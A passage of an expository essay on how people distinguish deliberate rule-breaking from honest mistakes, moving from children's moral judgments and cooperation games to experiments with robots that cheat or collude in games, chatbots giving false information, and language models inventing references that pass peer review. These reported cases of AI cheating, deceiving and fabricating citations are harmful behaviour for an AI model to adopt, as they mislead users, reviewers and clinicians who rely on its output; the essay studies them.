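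The coat rule is an especially good example because it is also a safety rule, and adults in Fiddick's experiment seem to have looked for accidental violations of such rules. Children, too, can see that a boy without a coat needs one and still say he has done nothing naughty.

Cosmides and Tooby report that five-year-olds can solve the full card problem, which is closer to the adult search task, when the rule is a social contract. This result doesn't show whether children search less for accidents, because it concerns the kind of rule. Evidence from younger children was limited for a long time. *Deontic and epistemic reasoning in children* (2011) points out that two much-cited 1996 studies had found preschoolers reasoning better about what is allowed than about what is true, and that nobody had replicated either one. It was also unclear whether the children had shown this advantage under the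 same conditions as adults.

### Slips and false beliefs

Children seem to learn to excuse some kinds of accident earlier than others. A girl who trips and tears someone's drawing has made a slip, because she didn't mean to tear anything. If she tears up the drawing because she mistakenly believes it is her own, she means to tear it but doesn't mean to destroy somebody else's. Proft and Rakoczy (2018) argue that the second case takes an extra step of reasoning. A child judging her has to work out from her false belief that she didn't intend the harm, and only then decide whether she did wrong. They therefore expect children to excuse slips earlier than mistaken beliefs, and existing studies seem to fit this, since children take account of slips from about three or four.

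*Five-year-old children value reasons in apologies for belief-based accidents* uses torn pictures to study the difference. Four- and five-year-olds watched two people each rip someone else's picture. Both apologised, but only one gave a reason. In one condition, both ripped the pictures happily and on purpose, and the reason was "I thought this was my picture". In the other, both looked shocked, and the reason was that the person had been trying to see the picture better. The children then chose which person they would rather help, play with and trust with a toy. The researchers expected the reason to matter only in the first condition, because a shocked face already shows that the ripping was an accident.

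The comparison shows how much an observer depends on outward signs to tell a mistake from a misdeed. Someone who acts confidently on a false belief looks the same as someone who does harm on purpose. People make most errors of fact with this kind of confidence. A clerk who enters the wrong date of birth usually types what she meant to type, so nothing in her manner reveals the error.

Children also seem to know that other people can't always see what someone intended. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew (2016) told 169 people (adults and children aged four to eight) stories about accidental harm from earlier studies, in which people had seemed to judge mainly by outcome. When Nobes and colleagues changed the questions, even four- and five-year-olds gave intention and outcome roughly equal weight in judging whether an act was acceptable and whether it deserved punishment. They then asked those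 who still judged punishment by outcome what parents should do if they found out what the child had intended, and a large majority now judged by intention. Some of them may have assumed at first that parents can't know what a child intended, and so will treat a bad outcome as deliberate.

An excuse can soften people's judgment even when the violation was intentional. Duke Today, Duke University's news outlet, describes an experiment in which 64 children aged three and five watched puppets promise to fetch a cool toy and come back without it. Some puppets explained that they had needed to help a friend with homework, some that they had wanted to watch television, and some gave no explanation. The children generally agreed that breaking the promise was wrong, but they were more understanding when the puppet had been helping someone. The helpful puppet chose to break its promise just as the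 lazy one did, so the children were responding to its motive.

Intention matters for good deeds too. Vaish, Hepach and Tomasello (2018) found that young children give more back to someone who meant to benefit them. A mechanism for catching cheats would not need to distinguish intended from unintended benefits. The distinction looks more like part of a general habit of judging people by what they were trying to do, which children apply to harm, promises and presents.

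### Who sticks in the memory

A victim has to remember a cheat to avoid him next time. Early studies found that people remember cheats better than cooperative partners, and some psychologists concluded that the cheater detection mechanism extends to memory. Later studies linked this better memory for cheats to surprise.

*Separating conditional and unconditional cooperation in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Bell, Mieth and Buchner, 2017) describes an earlier study by Bell's group in which participants played a game with partners whose faces looked either trustworthy or untrustworthy, and later had to say who had cheated. Participants remembered cheating better than cooperation when the partners looked trustworthy, but the reverse was true when the partners looked untrustworthy.

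Finding this takes some care, because people who have forgotten a partner can still guess from his face. Suppose a participant recognises the face of a man who cheated her. She remembers what he did with probability *d*, and if she doesn't remember, she guesses "cheat" with probability *g*. Her chance of a correct answer is then

**d + (1 − d) × g**

In an invented example, a participant remembers 20% of the cheats, regardless of expression. When she doesn't remember a face, she guesses "cheat" for 30% of the smiling faces and 70% of the angry ones. She will then classify 44% of the smiling cheats correctly and 76% of the angry ones. Judging by the raw scores, she would seem to remember angry-looking cheats far better, although the whole difference comes from guessing. Researchers can estimate memory and guessing separately by adding new faces to the test, since answers about those can only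 be guesses.

*Trustworthy Tricksters* (Süssenbach, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2016) used this method to test people who should be especially alert to cheats. In the study, 104 German students saw 50 male faces, each with a label such as "scientist" or "trickster", followed by a description of the man's behaviour. One man had stolen valuables from old people who trusted him, and another had risked his life to rescue a child from a frozen pond. Some tricksters had behaved well and some scientists badly. In a surprise test, the students had to say which faces they had seen and how each man had behaved. They also completed a questionnaire that measured their fear of being exploited by asking how strongly they reacted to being treated unfairly.

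The students who most feared exploitation remembered the trustworthy tricksters better than other students did, but were no better at remembering the dishonest ones. If memory served mainly to keep track of cheats, they should have remembered the dishonest ones unusually well. In a second study, fearful people also changed their opinion of a trickster more when he turned out to be decent than when he turned out as expected. Süssenbach and colleagues consider these findings incompatible with a cheater detection module.

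That conclusion about the card task is too strong. A mechanism could direct people's searches towards cheats while ordinary memory stores what they find. Süssenbach and colleagues also accept that people remember cheats well where cooperation is the norm, as it is in much of everyday life. But the findings do undermine the idea that people remember cheats better because they are cheats.

Another memory experiment gives less direct evidence for the same conclusion. Earlier studies had found that people remember words better after judging how useful each would be for survival. Sandry, Trafimow and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Memory*, tested whether thinking about other ancient problems has the same effect. They had 150 students rate ten words for relevance to each of ten situations or standards, then gave them a surprise recall test. On average, students remembered 2.39 of the ten words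 they had rated for survival, 1.97 of those rated for pleasantness and only 1.45 of those rated for detecting cheaters. Rating a random noun's relevance to cheating is very different from meeting a cheat, so the result is weak evidence about memory for people. It does count against a broad claim that the mind stores anything connected with cheating especially well.

None of these experiments compares a partner who cheated on purpose with one who let someone down by accident. Bell and colleagues chose the sequential game partly because a player who takes advantage of his partner after seeing her cooperate has plainly acted selfishly and can be called a cheat. The comparison would be worth making because the two accounts of memory predict different results. If memory depends on surprise, people should remember an accidental failure well whenever they expected the partner to deliver. If it depends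 on cheating, they should forget an accidental failure sooner than a deliberate one.

Remembering a failure is also different from holding it against someone. In Bell and colleagues' experiments, participants played a second game with the same partners instead of taking a memory test. They were no quicker to repay cheating with defection than to repay cooperation with cooperation. In the third experiment, participants learned that a partner's earlier behaviour no longer predicted what he would do next, and they were able to disregard past cheating as well as past cooperation. An honest mistake also usually reveals little about a partner's future behaviour, so people could remember it clearly and still treat him as before.

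### When luck spoils a fair deal

Laboratory games can separate what a player chose from what happened. Charness and Levine (2007) did this in *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes* with a wage game. An employer chose a high or a low wage, and chance then raised or lowered it, so a generous employer with bad luck and a mean one with good luck could leave a worker with similar pay. The worker knew both the employer's choice and the result, and could then reward or punish the employer. Workers responded largely to the choice, and were more inclined to punish an employer who had picked the low wage than one who had picked the high wage and had bad luck.

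In *It's the Thought That Counts*, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015) had pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes changed a player's move, so someone who chose to cooperate could end up defecting. When players could see only the result, they had to guess whether a defection was an accident, as in models of cooperation under error. When they could also see what their partner had chosen, they cooperated more, about as much as in games without errors.

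Most players in that game responded only to their partner's intention. But some punished accidental defections when cooperation brought only small gains, and some forgave an attempted defection when the gains were large and chance had turned the move into cooperation. So players who know that a loss was accidental still respond to it differently, partly because of the stakes.

People can punish a partner and still be willing to cooperate with him. In two experiments with 93 and 119 Californian students, Krasnow and colleagues told students about a partner's past behaviour and let them decide whether to trust him. If he then defected, they could punish him before deciding whether to cooperate again. Students were more willing to cooperate with defectors they had punished than with those they had let off. They also avoided putting effort into reforming defectors who were a risk only to others.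 Both results fit Krasnow and colleagues' view of punishment as bargaining. In all three sets of games, though, players learned about a partner's behaviour from the game or the experimenter without having to look for it.

### Speakers who are wrong and speakers who lie

A listener can come to believe something false because the speaker lied or was mistaken. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber, who helped develop the relevance account of the card task, and his colleagues argue that people guard against both. They say listeners check a speaker's competence, meaning whether the speaker is in a position to know, and benevolence, meaning whether the speaker intends to inform them honestly.

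The check on a speaker's benevolence resembles the search for cheats. Social contract theory has no counterpart to the check on competence, because an incompetent speaker exploits nobody. Yet if Sperber and colleagues are right, people depend so heavily on what others tell them that they need to watch for honest error as well as deceit. They would then have good reason to care about innocent mistakes in what they hear, even if they care less about mistakes in who gets a school place. The card task therefore would not rule out an evolved interest in innocent mistakes.

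In *Children's Trust in Previously Inaccurate Informants Who Were Well or Poorly Informed*, Nurmsoo and Robinson (2009) tested how children use a speaker's past errors. Children aged three to five tried to identify a hidden toy with the help of a puppet that had been wrong before. Some puppets had been wrong because they lacked the information they needed, and others had been wrong despite having it. When the puppet now had the right information, children believed it more often if a lack of information excused its earlier errors. If it had been well informed when it made those errors, they tended to ignore it and guess for themselves.

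Neither puppet was trying to deceive anyone, so an intention to cheat can't explain the difference. The children were, in effect, judging whether the cause of an error was likely to produce another, which is more useful than sorting errors into honest and dishonest ones. A speaker who couldn't see the toy yesterday may be reliable today, while one who looked at it and got it wrong probably isn't.

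Young children don't always manage this. In another experiment from the same year, Nurmsoo and Robinson had three- to five-year-olds watch two speakers name familiar objects. One speaker wore a blindfold and got the names wrong. The children preferred to learn new words from the speaker who had been right, even though the blindfold gave the other a good excuse. Perhaps they didn't connect the blindfold with the errors, or perhaps they thought a record of being right was the safer guide. Either way, they held the innocent mistakes against the speaker for longer than was fair.

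A speaker's motives also matter. *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims* describes an experiment in which a puppet made a false claim that would always lead to harm, and either wanted the harm to happen or didn't. Because the claim was equally false in both cases, any difference in children's judgements had to come from the puppet's intention. The paper also cites earlier research on how children between three and a half and five and a half judge accidents. Those who understood that a person can hold a false belief were more likely to think that someone who had caused harm by accident had good intentions, and less likely to want her punished.

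Understanding false beliefs may also make children better at catching errors, because they can then expect an honest person to be wrong sometimes. A child who assumes that everyone knows what she knows has no reason to check what a friendly speaker tells her. But these experiments can't confirm this, because a child who judges a puppet's false claim already knows, or is about to learn, that it is false.

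### Looking without being told

In nearly all of this work, the researchers reveal the violation to participants. The picture shows the missing coat, the game displays the defection, or the toy comes out of its hiding place and proves the puppet wrong. Intention then strongly affects whom people blame and how they respond. But because participants don't have to find the violation themselves, these studies can't show that accidents go unnoticed.

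Researchers could study what children notice by leaving out the question about naughtiness. Children might watch a short film of several events in a playground, including one child going out without the coat that the rule requires. The child would leave it behind on purpose in half the films and by accident in the other half. An adult would then ask only what had happened. If children notice accidents less readily than misdeeds, fewer of them should mention the missing coat when the child left it behind by accident. The coat would need to be equally easy to see in both versions, because a child who throws a coat on the floor attracts attention whether or not she is breaking a rule.

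Studying how people search for cheats and mistakes would require a different experiment, in which players pay to check. Suppose a player makes 20 deals, each with a new partner who owes her $5. In one deal out of ten, she doesn't receive the money. She can find out only by paying 20 cents to check, and if the money is missing, she gets it back. One group of players learns that partners sometimes keep the money on purpose, while the other learns that partners sometimes press the wrong key.

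Each check is worth 30 cents ($5 / 10 − $0.20) to players in both groups. Exposing a cheat brings no extra benefit, because the player will never meet him again, so someone who cares only about the payoff should check every deal in either group. If players told about wrong keys checked less often, they would be giving up money only because the losses were innocent, and the intention effect would have appeared in a search without a conditional rule or cards.

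## Whether people see cheating in a machine that breaks a rule

In the studies described so far, the suspects were people, or puppets standing in for people. Anyone judging them could assume they had intentions, and only had to decide whether they broke the rule on purpose. With a machine, people first have to decide whether it can have intentions at all. Suppose a robot playing rock-paper-scissors shows rock, its opponent shows paper, and the robot switches to scissors. The opponent might call this cheating or report a fault.

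### A robot that changes its hand

In 2010, Short and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on how people respond to a cheating robot. One group played against a robot that followed the rules, a second against a robot that sometimes announced it had won a round it had lost, and a third against a robot that changed its gesture to win. Players spoke more to the robots that cheated, which the researchers took as a sign that players saw the robot as an agent, meaning something that acts on purpose. Players also saw more agency in the robot that changed its gesture than in the one that only announced a false result.

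A false announcement is easier to blame on a fault, because a robot could announce the wrong winner just by misreading the player's hand. But a robot that switches to scissors just after its opponent shows paper seems to have read the hand correctly, and the obvious explanation is that it wants to win. Short and colleagues concluded that players inferred this.

However, a robot that changes its gesture also makes an extra movement, and movement alone can make things seem alive. Decades earlier, the psychologist Albert Michotte had found that people saw wishes and intentions in a plain square if it appeared to hurry away from another square. To separate the effect of cheating from the effect of movement, Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues had 83 people play against a robot that changed its gesture in one of four ways (*Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*, 2015).

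| The robot changes its gesture | Effect on the robot | Effect on the player |
|---|---|---|
| to win | Better off | Worse off |
| to lose | Worse off | Better off |
| from a win to a draw | Worse off | Better off |
| from a loss to a draw | Better off | Worse off |

Players were more likely to see the robot as an agent when it changed its gesture to win than in any other case, both during the game and afterwards. They were also more likely to mention the change of gesture. This counts against movement as the explanation for the earlier result, since movement should have made the robot seem equally purposeful in all four cases. Litoiu and colleagues concluded that people have a cheating detector and that a robot can set it off.

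In these games, a robot that changes its hand and loses is the closest case to a machine mistake. It breaks the same rule as the robot that changes its hand to win, but the player can see no purpose in the change.

### Cheating, bad outcomes and bad manners

There are other possible explanations besides a cheating detector. People also tend to attribute bad outcomes to an outside force, so players may think the robot has a will simply because they lost a round. Or perhaps breaking any social norm makes a robot seem to have a mind. If a man drops an empty carton in the street, people explain it by something about him, such as laziness, whereas custom is enough to explain why he would put it in a bin.

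*Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot* (Yasuda, Doheny and colleagues, 2020) describes all three explanations and tests the one about norms. Eighty people from around Yale University, in four groups of 20, each played 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a small humanoid robot that a researcher controlled from another room. The robot behaved normally for ten rounds. The next two times it lost, it changed its gesture and claimed the win, cursed, told the player "you still suck at this game", or paused to stretch its hand, depending on the group.

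| What the robot did | Average share of a player's words spoken in those two rounds |
|---|---|
| Changed its gesture to win | 35% |
| Insulted the player | 15% |
| Cursed | 10% |
| Stretched its hand | 7% |

Players whose robot stretched its hand spoke no more than usual in those two rounds, which make up 7% of the game, while players whose robot cheated spoke about a third of their words in them. The difference between cheating and cursing is statistically significant, but the difference between cheating and insults falls just short of significance (p = .061). Players also differed widely within each group. The curses and insults amused more people than the cheating did, while the cheating left more people angry, confused or surprised.

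After the game, players wrote descriptions of the robot. Two coders who didn't know which group each player was in checked the descriptions for signs that the player saw the robot as an agent. Players the robot had cheated saw it as an agent more often than players in the stretching group. One cheated player wrote that the robot had "rigged the game in his own favor".

Yasuda and colleagues found no support for the idea that any broken norm makes a robot seem like an agent. The word counts fit this conclusion better than the written descriptions, which did not differ reliably between cheated players and players who heard curses or insults. These three groups all described the robot as an agent more often than the stretching group did, so rudeness may have a smaller effect that 20 players per group were too few to confirm. The robot also used the same curse or insult both times, which may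 have made it seem more mechanical.

The results fit a cheating detector and a bias towards bad outcomes equally well. The robot that cursed or insulted the player still conceded the round, so only cheating took anything away from players. The draws in the 2015 experiment don't distinguish between the two explanations either. A robot that turns a loss into a draw gains something it hasn't earned and takes a win away from the player, so both explanations predict a fairly strong reaction.

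In rock-paper-scissors, whatever one side gains, the other loses. Researchers could separate gain from harm with a game in which each player collects coins from a bank. In one version, the robot would break a rule to take an extra coin from the bank, and the human player would lose nothing. In the other, it would break a rule by knocking one of the player's coins off the table, and would gain nothing itself. The robot should seem more purposeful in the first version if people have a cheating detector, and in the second if they are reacting to bad outcomes.

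### When the cheat could be human

People may think a robot cheated and still see less intention in it than in a person. Ullman, Leite and colleagues (2014), in *Smart Human, Smarter Robot*, compared reactions to a human and a robot using videos of Battleship. In this board game, each player tries to guess where the other's ships are. Of the 179 people whose answers counted, 87 watched a human player called Kevin and 92 watched a robot called Kevin. Everyone saw Kevin play honestly in one video and cheat in the other, by moving a ship out of the line of fire and calling a hit a miss. The viewers had already read that players must not move their ships. After each video, they rated Kevin from 1 to 7.

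| Average rating | Honest human | Cheating human | Honest robot | Cheating robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | 5.63 | 2.36 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | 4.91 | 5.29 |

Cheating destroyed trust in the robot almost as much as in the human. It also made the robot seem slightly more intelligent and the human slightly less so, perhaps because viewers didn't expect a robot to be able to cheat.

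Cheating raised the intentionality rating by 0.79 points for the human and 0.38 for the robot. This suggests that people see about half as much extra intention when the cheat is a machine, but the difference between the two increases could be due to chance (p = .09). Ullman and colleagues suspect that the question confused some viewers. It asked them to rate Kevin's intentionality in general, not whether he had moved the ship on purpose, and they could not say that the robot had malfunctioned.

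The viewers saw more intention in a player who cheated. They had lost nothing themselves, so a need to blame someone for their own bad luck can't explain this, although they did watch the player who was cheated lose.

People who react strongly to cheating don't always see a strong intention behind it. In a later study, people played against either a cheating robot or a cheating human. Players were hostile to the robot but not to the human, yet they rated the robot as less of an agent. They may shout at a robot because it surprises them, or because they don't have to worry about its feelings. The number of words people say to a cheating robot is therefore a rough measure of how much intention they see in it.

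### Two lamps and a wrong answer

The robots in these early experiments had heads and hands, and most talked. In an experiment that Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel published as *Scammed By Robots* in 2025, two robots that looked like desk lamps and never spoke still convinced people of a plot. Each of the 48 participants bet chocolate coins on which of three cards on a tablet was the ace. A "Dealer" robot appeared to shuffle the cards and played against the participant. An "Advisor" robot pressed a button to recommend a card.

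For half the participants, the Advisor was right in all ten rounds. For the other half, it was right in the first nine rounds and wrong in the last, which was double or nothing, so they lost all their coins to the Dealer. The two robots then turned towards each other and made the same cheerful movement.

The researchers avoided asking directly about collusion so that participants could interpret the wrong answer as an error. In open interviews, 18 of the 24 people who had received the bad advice brought up the robots' intentions. Sixteen said the robots had worked together to deceive them, and two called the answer a mistake. None of the 24 people who had received good advice throughout discussed the robots' intentions.

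The Advisor had broken no stated rule, and it is very ordinary for a machine to give a wrong answer. But this wrong answer came with strong signs of a motive, since the Dealer gained from it and the two robots celebrated together. As in the school stories, participants could see both a benefit and an intention, so the experiment doesn't show that people usually take a machine's errors for deceit.

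A version with fewer signs that the robots were working together would be more informative. When participants ignored the Advisor's recommendation and lost, it lowered itself as if disappointed. If it did the same after its own wrong answer, participants would lose just as much, but the robots would no longer seem to be allies. If most people still called the answer deceit, the loss or the Dealer's gain would be enough to explain why. If most called it a mistake instead, that would suggest the celebration had led people to see deceit in the original version.

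Participants also rated the Advisor as less competent after the bad advice, whereas the Battleship viewers had thought a cheating robot more intelligent. Heimann Saadon and colleagues suggest that people felt so betrayed that they could see nothing good in the robot. But the robot's last and most important answer had been wrong, so some people may have doubted its ability as well as its honesty. The experience also affected how they saw other machines. Of the 20 people in the bad-advice group who talked about robots in general, 15 were negative, compared with one of 22 in the other group.

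People look for motives even when a machine offers them something good. In 2026, Vonasch reported an experiment in which people read about a human or one of five robots offering them a free parking space. In some versions, the offer came with an extra $10 and no explanation. The unexplained money led people to attribute more mind to the human or robot offering it. Earlier research with a single type of robot had found that people suspect ulterior motives when a robot makes such an offer, though less than when a human does.

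In the parking story, nobody broke a rule or lost anything, so it doesn't fit the idea that people see minds only behind bad outcomes, unless people expected the offer to turn out badly. People may instead look for a motive when a machine's behaviour has no ordinary explanation. But surprise can't be the whole explanation, because a robot that throws away a winning hand is also surprising, and players saw less agency in it than in a robot that cheated to win.

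### Blame without much of a motive

A machine can also upset people by getting something wrong when it has nothing obvious to gain. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* describes an experiment in which a robot called Robovie gave 40 students a false count of the items they had found in a scavenger hunt, costing them a $20 prize. Most of them argued with Robovie, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% held it at least somewhat morally accountable, less than they would have held a person but more than a vending machine.

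A robot has no obvious use for $20, and an honest miscount would have cost the students just as much. Their reaction suggests that a large enough loss, or a robot that seems able to understand an argument, can make some people accuse a machine of dishonesty even when they can't see what it would gain. But the other 35% didn't hold the robot accountable at all, and the figures don't show how many students thought it had just miscounted.

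When people believe a robot has lied on purpose, they care about the reason. In *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, Brewer Gillham (2024) reports that people accepted a robot's lie about the outside world if it spared someone pain, but not a lie about the robot's own abilities. These lies were deliberate, so the comparison shows only that a good purpose can excuse a machine, as it can a person.

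More often, people know what a machine did but not why. In 2021, César Hidalgo and colleagues reported that people judge machines more by outcomes and humans more by intentions. If a driver swerves to avoid a child and hits a parked car, people can give her credit for trying to protect the child. If a self-driving car does the same, they may look mainly at the damage. Whether an act was accidental or deliberate would then matter less when people judge a machine than when they judge a person.

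The desk lamp gave the players who felt betrayed an intention to judge, because it had acted like a partner for nine rounds and then celebrated with the other side. Many automated systems give no such signals. A program that rejects a loan application produces only the rejection, so people have little else to judge it by.

Judging by outcomes doesn't always make people harsher. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found that discrimination by an algorithm angers people less than the same discrimination by a person, because they see less of a prejudiced motive in it. Suppose a hiring program and a manager each reject 50 qualified women. The harm to these women is the same, and the program may go on to reject many more, but people will be angrier with the manager. Weaker outrage could also mean fewer complaints about the program, which would give the employer less reason to examine its other decisions,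 even if the employer knows it has done harm.

Chatbots fall between the lamps and the hiring program. They talk like partners, but when they say something false, it is often unclear whether anyone gains. The robot experiments suggest that people are more likely to call a false statement a lie when it helps the chatbot's owner. For example, a shop's chatbot might tell a customer she has 14 days to return a coat when she has 30. If she believes it, the shop may avoid a refund. The same chatbot might give her the wrong opening hours, so that she wastes a trip and the shop loses a sale.

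A researcher could show people both errors, matched so that the customer loses about as much time and money in each, and ask whether each was a lie or a mistake. If people called the wrong deadline a lie more often, the shop's gain would be a more likely explanation than the customer's loss. The researcher should also ask who lied, because people who think a chatbot can't lie may still believe the shop designed it to mislead customers.

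### Seeing the change or complaining about it

In nearly all of these studies, as in the research on children, memory and games, people learned of the violation without having to look for it. Those studies therefore did not test whether a visible motive helps people notice a violation.

The 2015 rock-paper-scissors experiment comes closest to testing it. The change of gesture was brief, and players were already looking at the robot's hand, so they didn't have to search. They mentioned the change more often when it made the robot win. Perhaps the robot's gain made the change easier to notice.

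But players who said nothing may have seen the change and thought it not worth mentioning. A player has a reason to protest if the robot's switch makes them lose the round, and to keep quiet if it makes them win. The result therefore depends on both what players noticed and how they chose to respond.

To separate noticing from complaining, researchers could stop the game just after the robot changes its gesture and ask every player which gesture it showed first. Players who missed the change should name the final gesture. The question should come before the robot announces a result, because an unexpected "I win" could prompt players to go back over what they had just seen. If more players named the first gesture when the change made the robot win, the visible gain would be helping them notice. If the numbers were equal, players would be noticing changes that gained the robot nothing just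 as often, but mentioning them less.

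## Whether people miss machine mistakes because no motive is visible

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, sometimes cite articles that nobody wrote. A model can easily invent a reference, but it gains nothing by doing so and presumably doesn't mean to deceive anyone. The closest match in the school experiment by Cosmides and colleagues is the story about volunteers who had no child in school, could easily have broken the rule, and might have done so by mistake. Only 23% of students chose the right cards for that story, compared with 64% for the story about mothers who planned to cheat.

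This suggests that people will search poorly for machine mistakes, because they search poorly for violations when nothing points to a cheat, and a typical machine mistake doesn't point to one. The argument assumes that a false statement is like a breach of a social contract, and that checking a document is like choosing cards.

### What carries over from the cards

The school rule rations places that parents want, whereas a rule that every reference must exist doesn't ration anything. The reference rule may therefore be more like the story about the retired secretary, which left out the exchange (10% correct), or the rule about matching codes on student documents (6%). If so, the lack of a social contract could by itself explain why people check references poorly, and the lack of a motive might add little. People would also check poorly for every other factual error, whoever made it.

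There can also be a person with a motive behind an invented reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten models gave no formal references in 3,030 responses when nobody asked for any. Invented references therefore usually follow a request, and a scientist who pastes the model's list into a paper may save days of reading. A reviewer who thinks about the program sees an aimless slip, as in the 23% school story. But a reviewer who thinks about the author sees a benefit and an easy opportunity, and may suspect intention too, so the same false reference could fit the other school story.

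The second assumption has a bigger problem. Suppose we put the rule about references on cards: "if a paper cites an article, then that article exists". The four cards would read "cited", "not cited", "exists" and "does not exist". Someone with a reference list has only "cited" cards, and turns one over by looking up the article. Nobody can start from the "does not exist" card, because that would mean going through non-existent articles to see whether the paper cites them.

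The "cited" card is P, which most people choose even when the rule is descriptive. The usual mistakes on the card task, leaving out not-Q or adding Q, can't happen with a reference list. People who miss an invented reference have usually made the simpler mistake of not checking it.

Some checks involve the same choice as the card task. To find out whether a program has given access only to approved staff, an auditor can start from the people with access or from the people without approval. The card results apply more directly to that check than to checking a reference list. With a reference list, at most the effect might carry over as less effort, with readers looking up fewer references when they see no sign of cheating. The card task can't measure effort, because choosing a card takes no work.

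### Wrong advice that doctors accepted

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial that tested how physicians respond to errors in AI advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. The researchers put serious clinical errors into the suggestions for one randomly chosen group, while the control group got error-free suggestions. The group with the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

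That result measures how much the errors hurt but doesn't show how many the physicians caught. A physician who spotted an error and ignored the advice would still have had less help than someone in the control group. Everyone had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether training reduced the harm.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives more detailed figures from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust much as the desk lamp's nine good tips did. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

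| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as beginners to get the rating right when the suggestion was wrong, but even they got it wrong more than half the time. The table probably overstates the harm, because correct suggestions would have raised the scores in the middle column. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals that did include a comparison with unaided work. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

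In these experiments, unlike in the card task, the doctors' job was to diagnose patients, and searching the advice for errors was at most a means to that end. Some may never have checked the advice, while others may have seen a problem but followed the advice anyway.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* offers a hint that doctors can notice a problem with a model's answer without improving their own diagnosis. Physicians gave a diagnosis, then tried again after seeing a language model's answer. When the model gave what the paper calls a biased response, their second attempts were often no better than their first, and some were worse. But they tended to rate these responses poorly, and an unchanged diagnosis may mean that a physician resisted the advice. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the main odds ratio that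 runs from about 6 to almost 5,900.

People outside medicine also sometimes accept claims they doubt. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied people using a language model whose answers contained plausible false information, planted for the study. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 77 people used the model to answer a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The people who relied on it most often copied whole paragraphs and skipped the reading they needed to understand the task. Some also hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it. The lack of a motive might explain why people copy without checking, but it doesn't explain well why they accept a statement that already looks doubtful.

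### Invented references in reviewed papers

Scientific reviewers are closer to the supervisor in the school story, since finding faults is part of their job. GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, examined 4,841 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. It found at least 100 invented references across 51 of them, or about 1%. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. GPTZero used the results to promote its citation checker, so it had a reason to look for striking cases.

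One of the papers cited work by "John Doe and Jane Smith". An attentive reader would probably have questioned that entry, so the reviewers may not have read the reference list at all. Or perhaps someone noticed the names and assumed they were placeholders that the authors would replace.

A much larger audit appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and classed 4,046 as fabricated. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026) reports that about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference in 2023. In the first seven weeks of 2026, the rate was one in 277. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers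 that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate a far higher rate. They counted references whose titles matched no known publication and attributed the rise since late 2022 to language models. For journal articles in the same biomedical archive, they estimate that the share of invented references had reached 0.27%, or about one in 370, by August 2025. The *Lancet* figures for early 2026 imply about one in 6,900, if papers had the usual number of references.

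The two teams' different methods probably explain much of this gap. Topaz's team checked only references with an identifier from PubMed, a medical database, and an article that doesn't exist is less likely to have one. Zhao and colleagues included references without identifiers, but their figure is a statistical estimate, not a count of references confirmed to be made up.

Zhao and colleagues also come closest to measuring how many invented references reviewers catch. They traced 2,241 biology preprints, papers posted before journal review, to their published versions and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Editors and reviewers therefore removed at most about 15%, and authors may have dropped some of those for other reasons. On arXiv, a large preprint repository, an estimated 78.8% of invented references got past the moderators, who don't systematically check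 reference lists.

Even someone who looks for invented references can miss one. Topaz described a near miss to the Chinese journalist 林 (2026) in an interview, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked every reference because he knew that chatbots invent sources. An editor still found one that didn't exist. Topaz expected innocent errors and searched for them, so he is a counterexample to the claim that people search only when they see a motive. The chatbot may have added the reference during a later revision, after he had finished checking.

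In November 2026, a headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that invented references "may be a thing of the past". This is plausible, because software can look up every title in a reference list. But Zhao and colleagues consider it more common, and harder to detect, for a paper to cite a real article that doesn't support its claim. Finding that kind of error requires reading the article.

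### Explanations that need no motive

Rare errors are hard to find, whoever made them. Studies of visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as weapons are in X-ray images of luggage. Checking for rare errors also takes a long time. If it takes a minute to look up a reference, a reviewer would need about six hours to find one invented reference at Zhao and colleagues' rate, and 115 hours at the *Lancet* rate. Most reviewers would have better uses for the time, even if they knew that a cheat had written the list. But rarity alone can't explain what happened to the radiologists, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

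Machine errors also look plausible. Invented references usually have the right format, a plausible date and the names of real researchers in the field. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that readers miss errors because the wording is plausible, they take shortcuts, and checking is a burden. This seems likely for ordinary readers of chatbot answers. However, *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the studies it found had directly tested whether fluent language makes people defer more. The radiologists also deferred to a suggested category, which contained no fluent prose.

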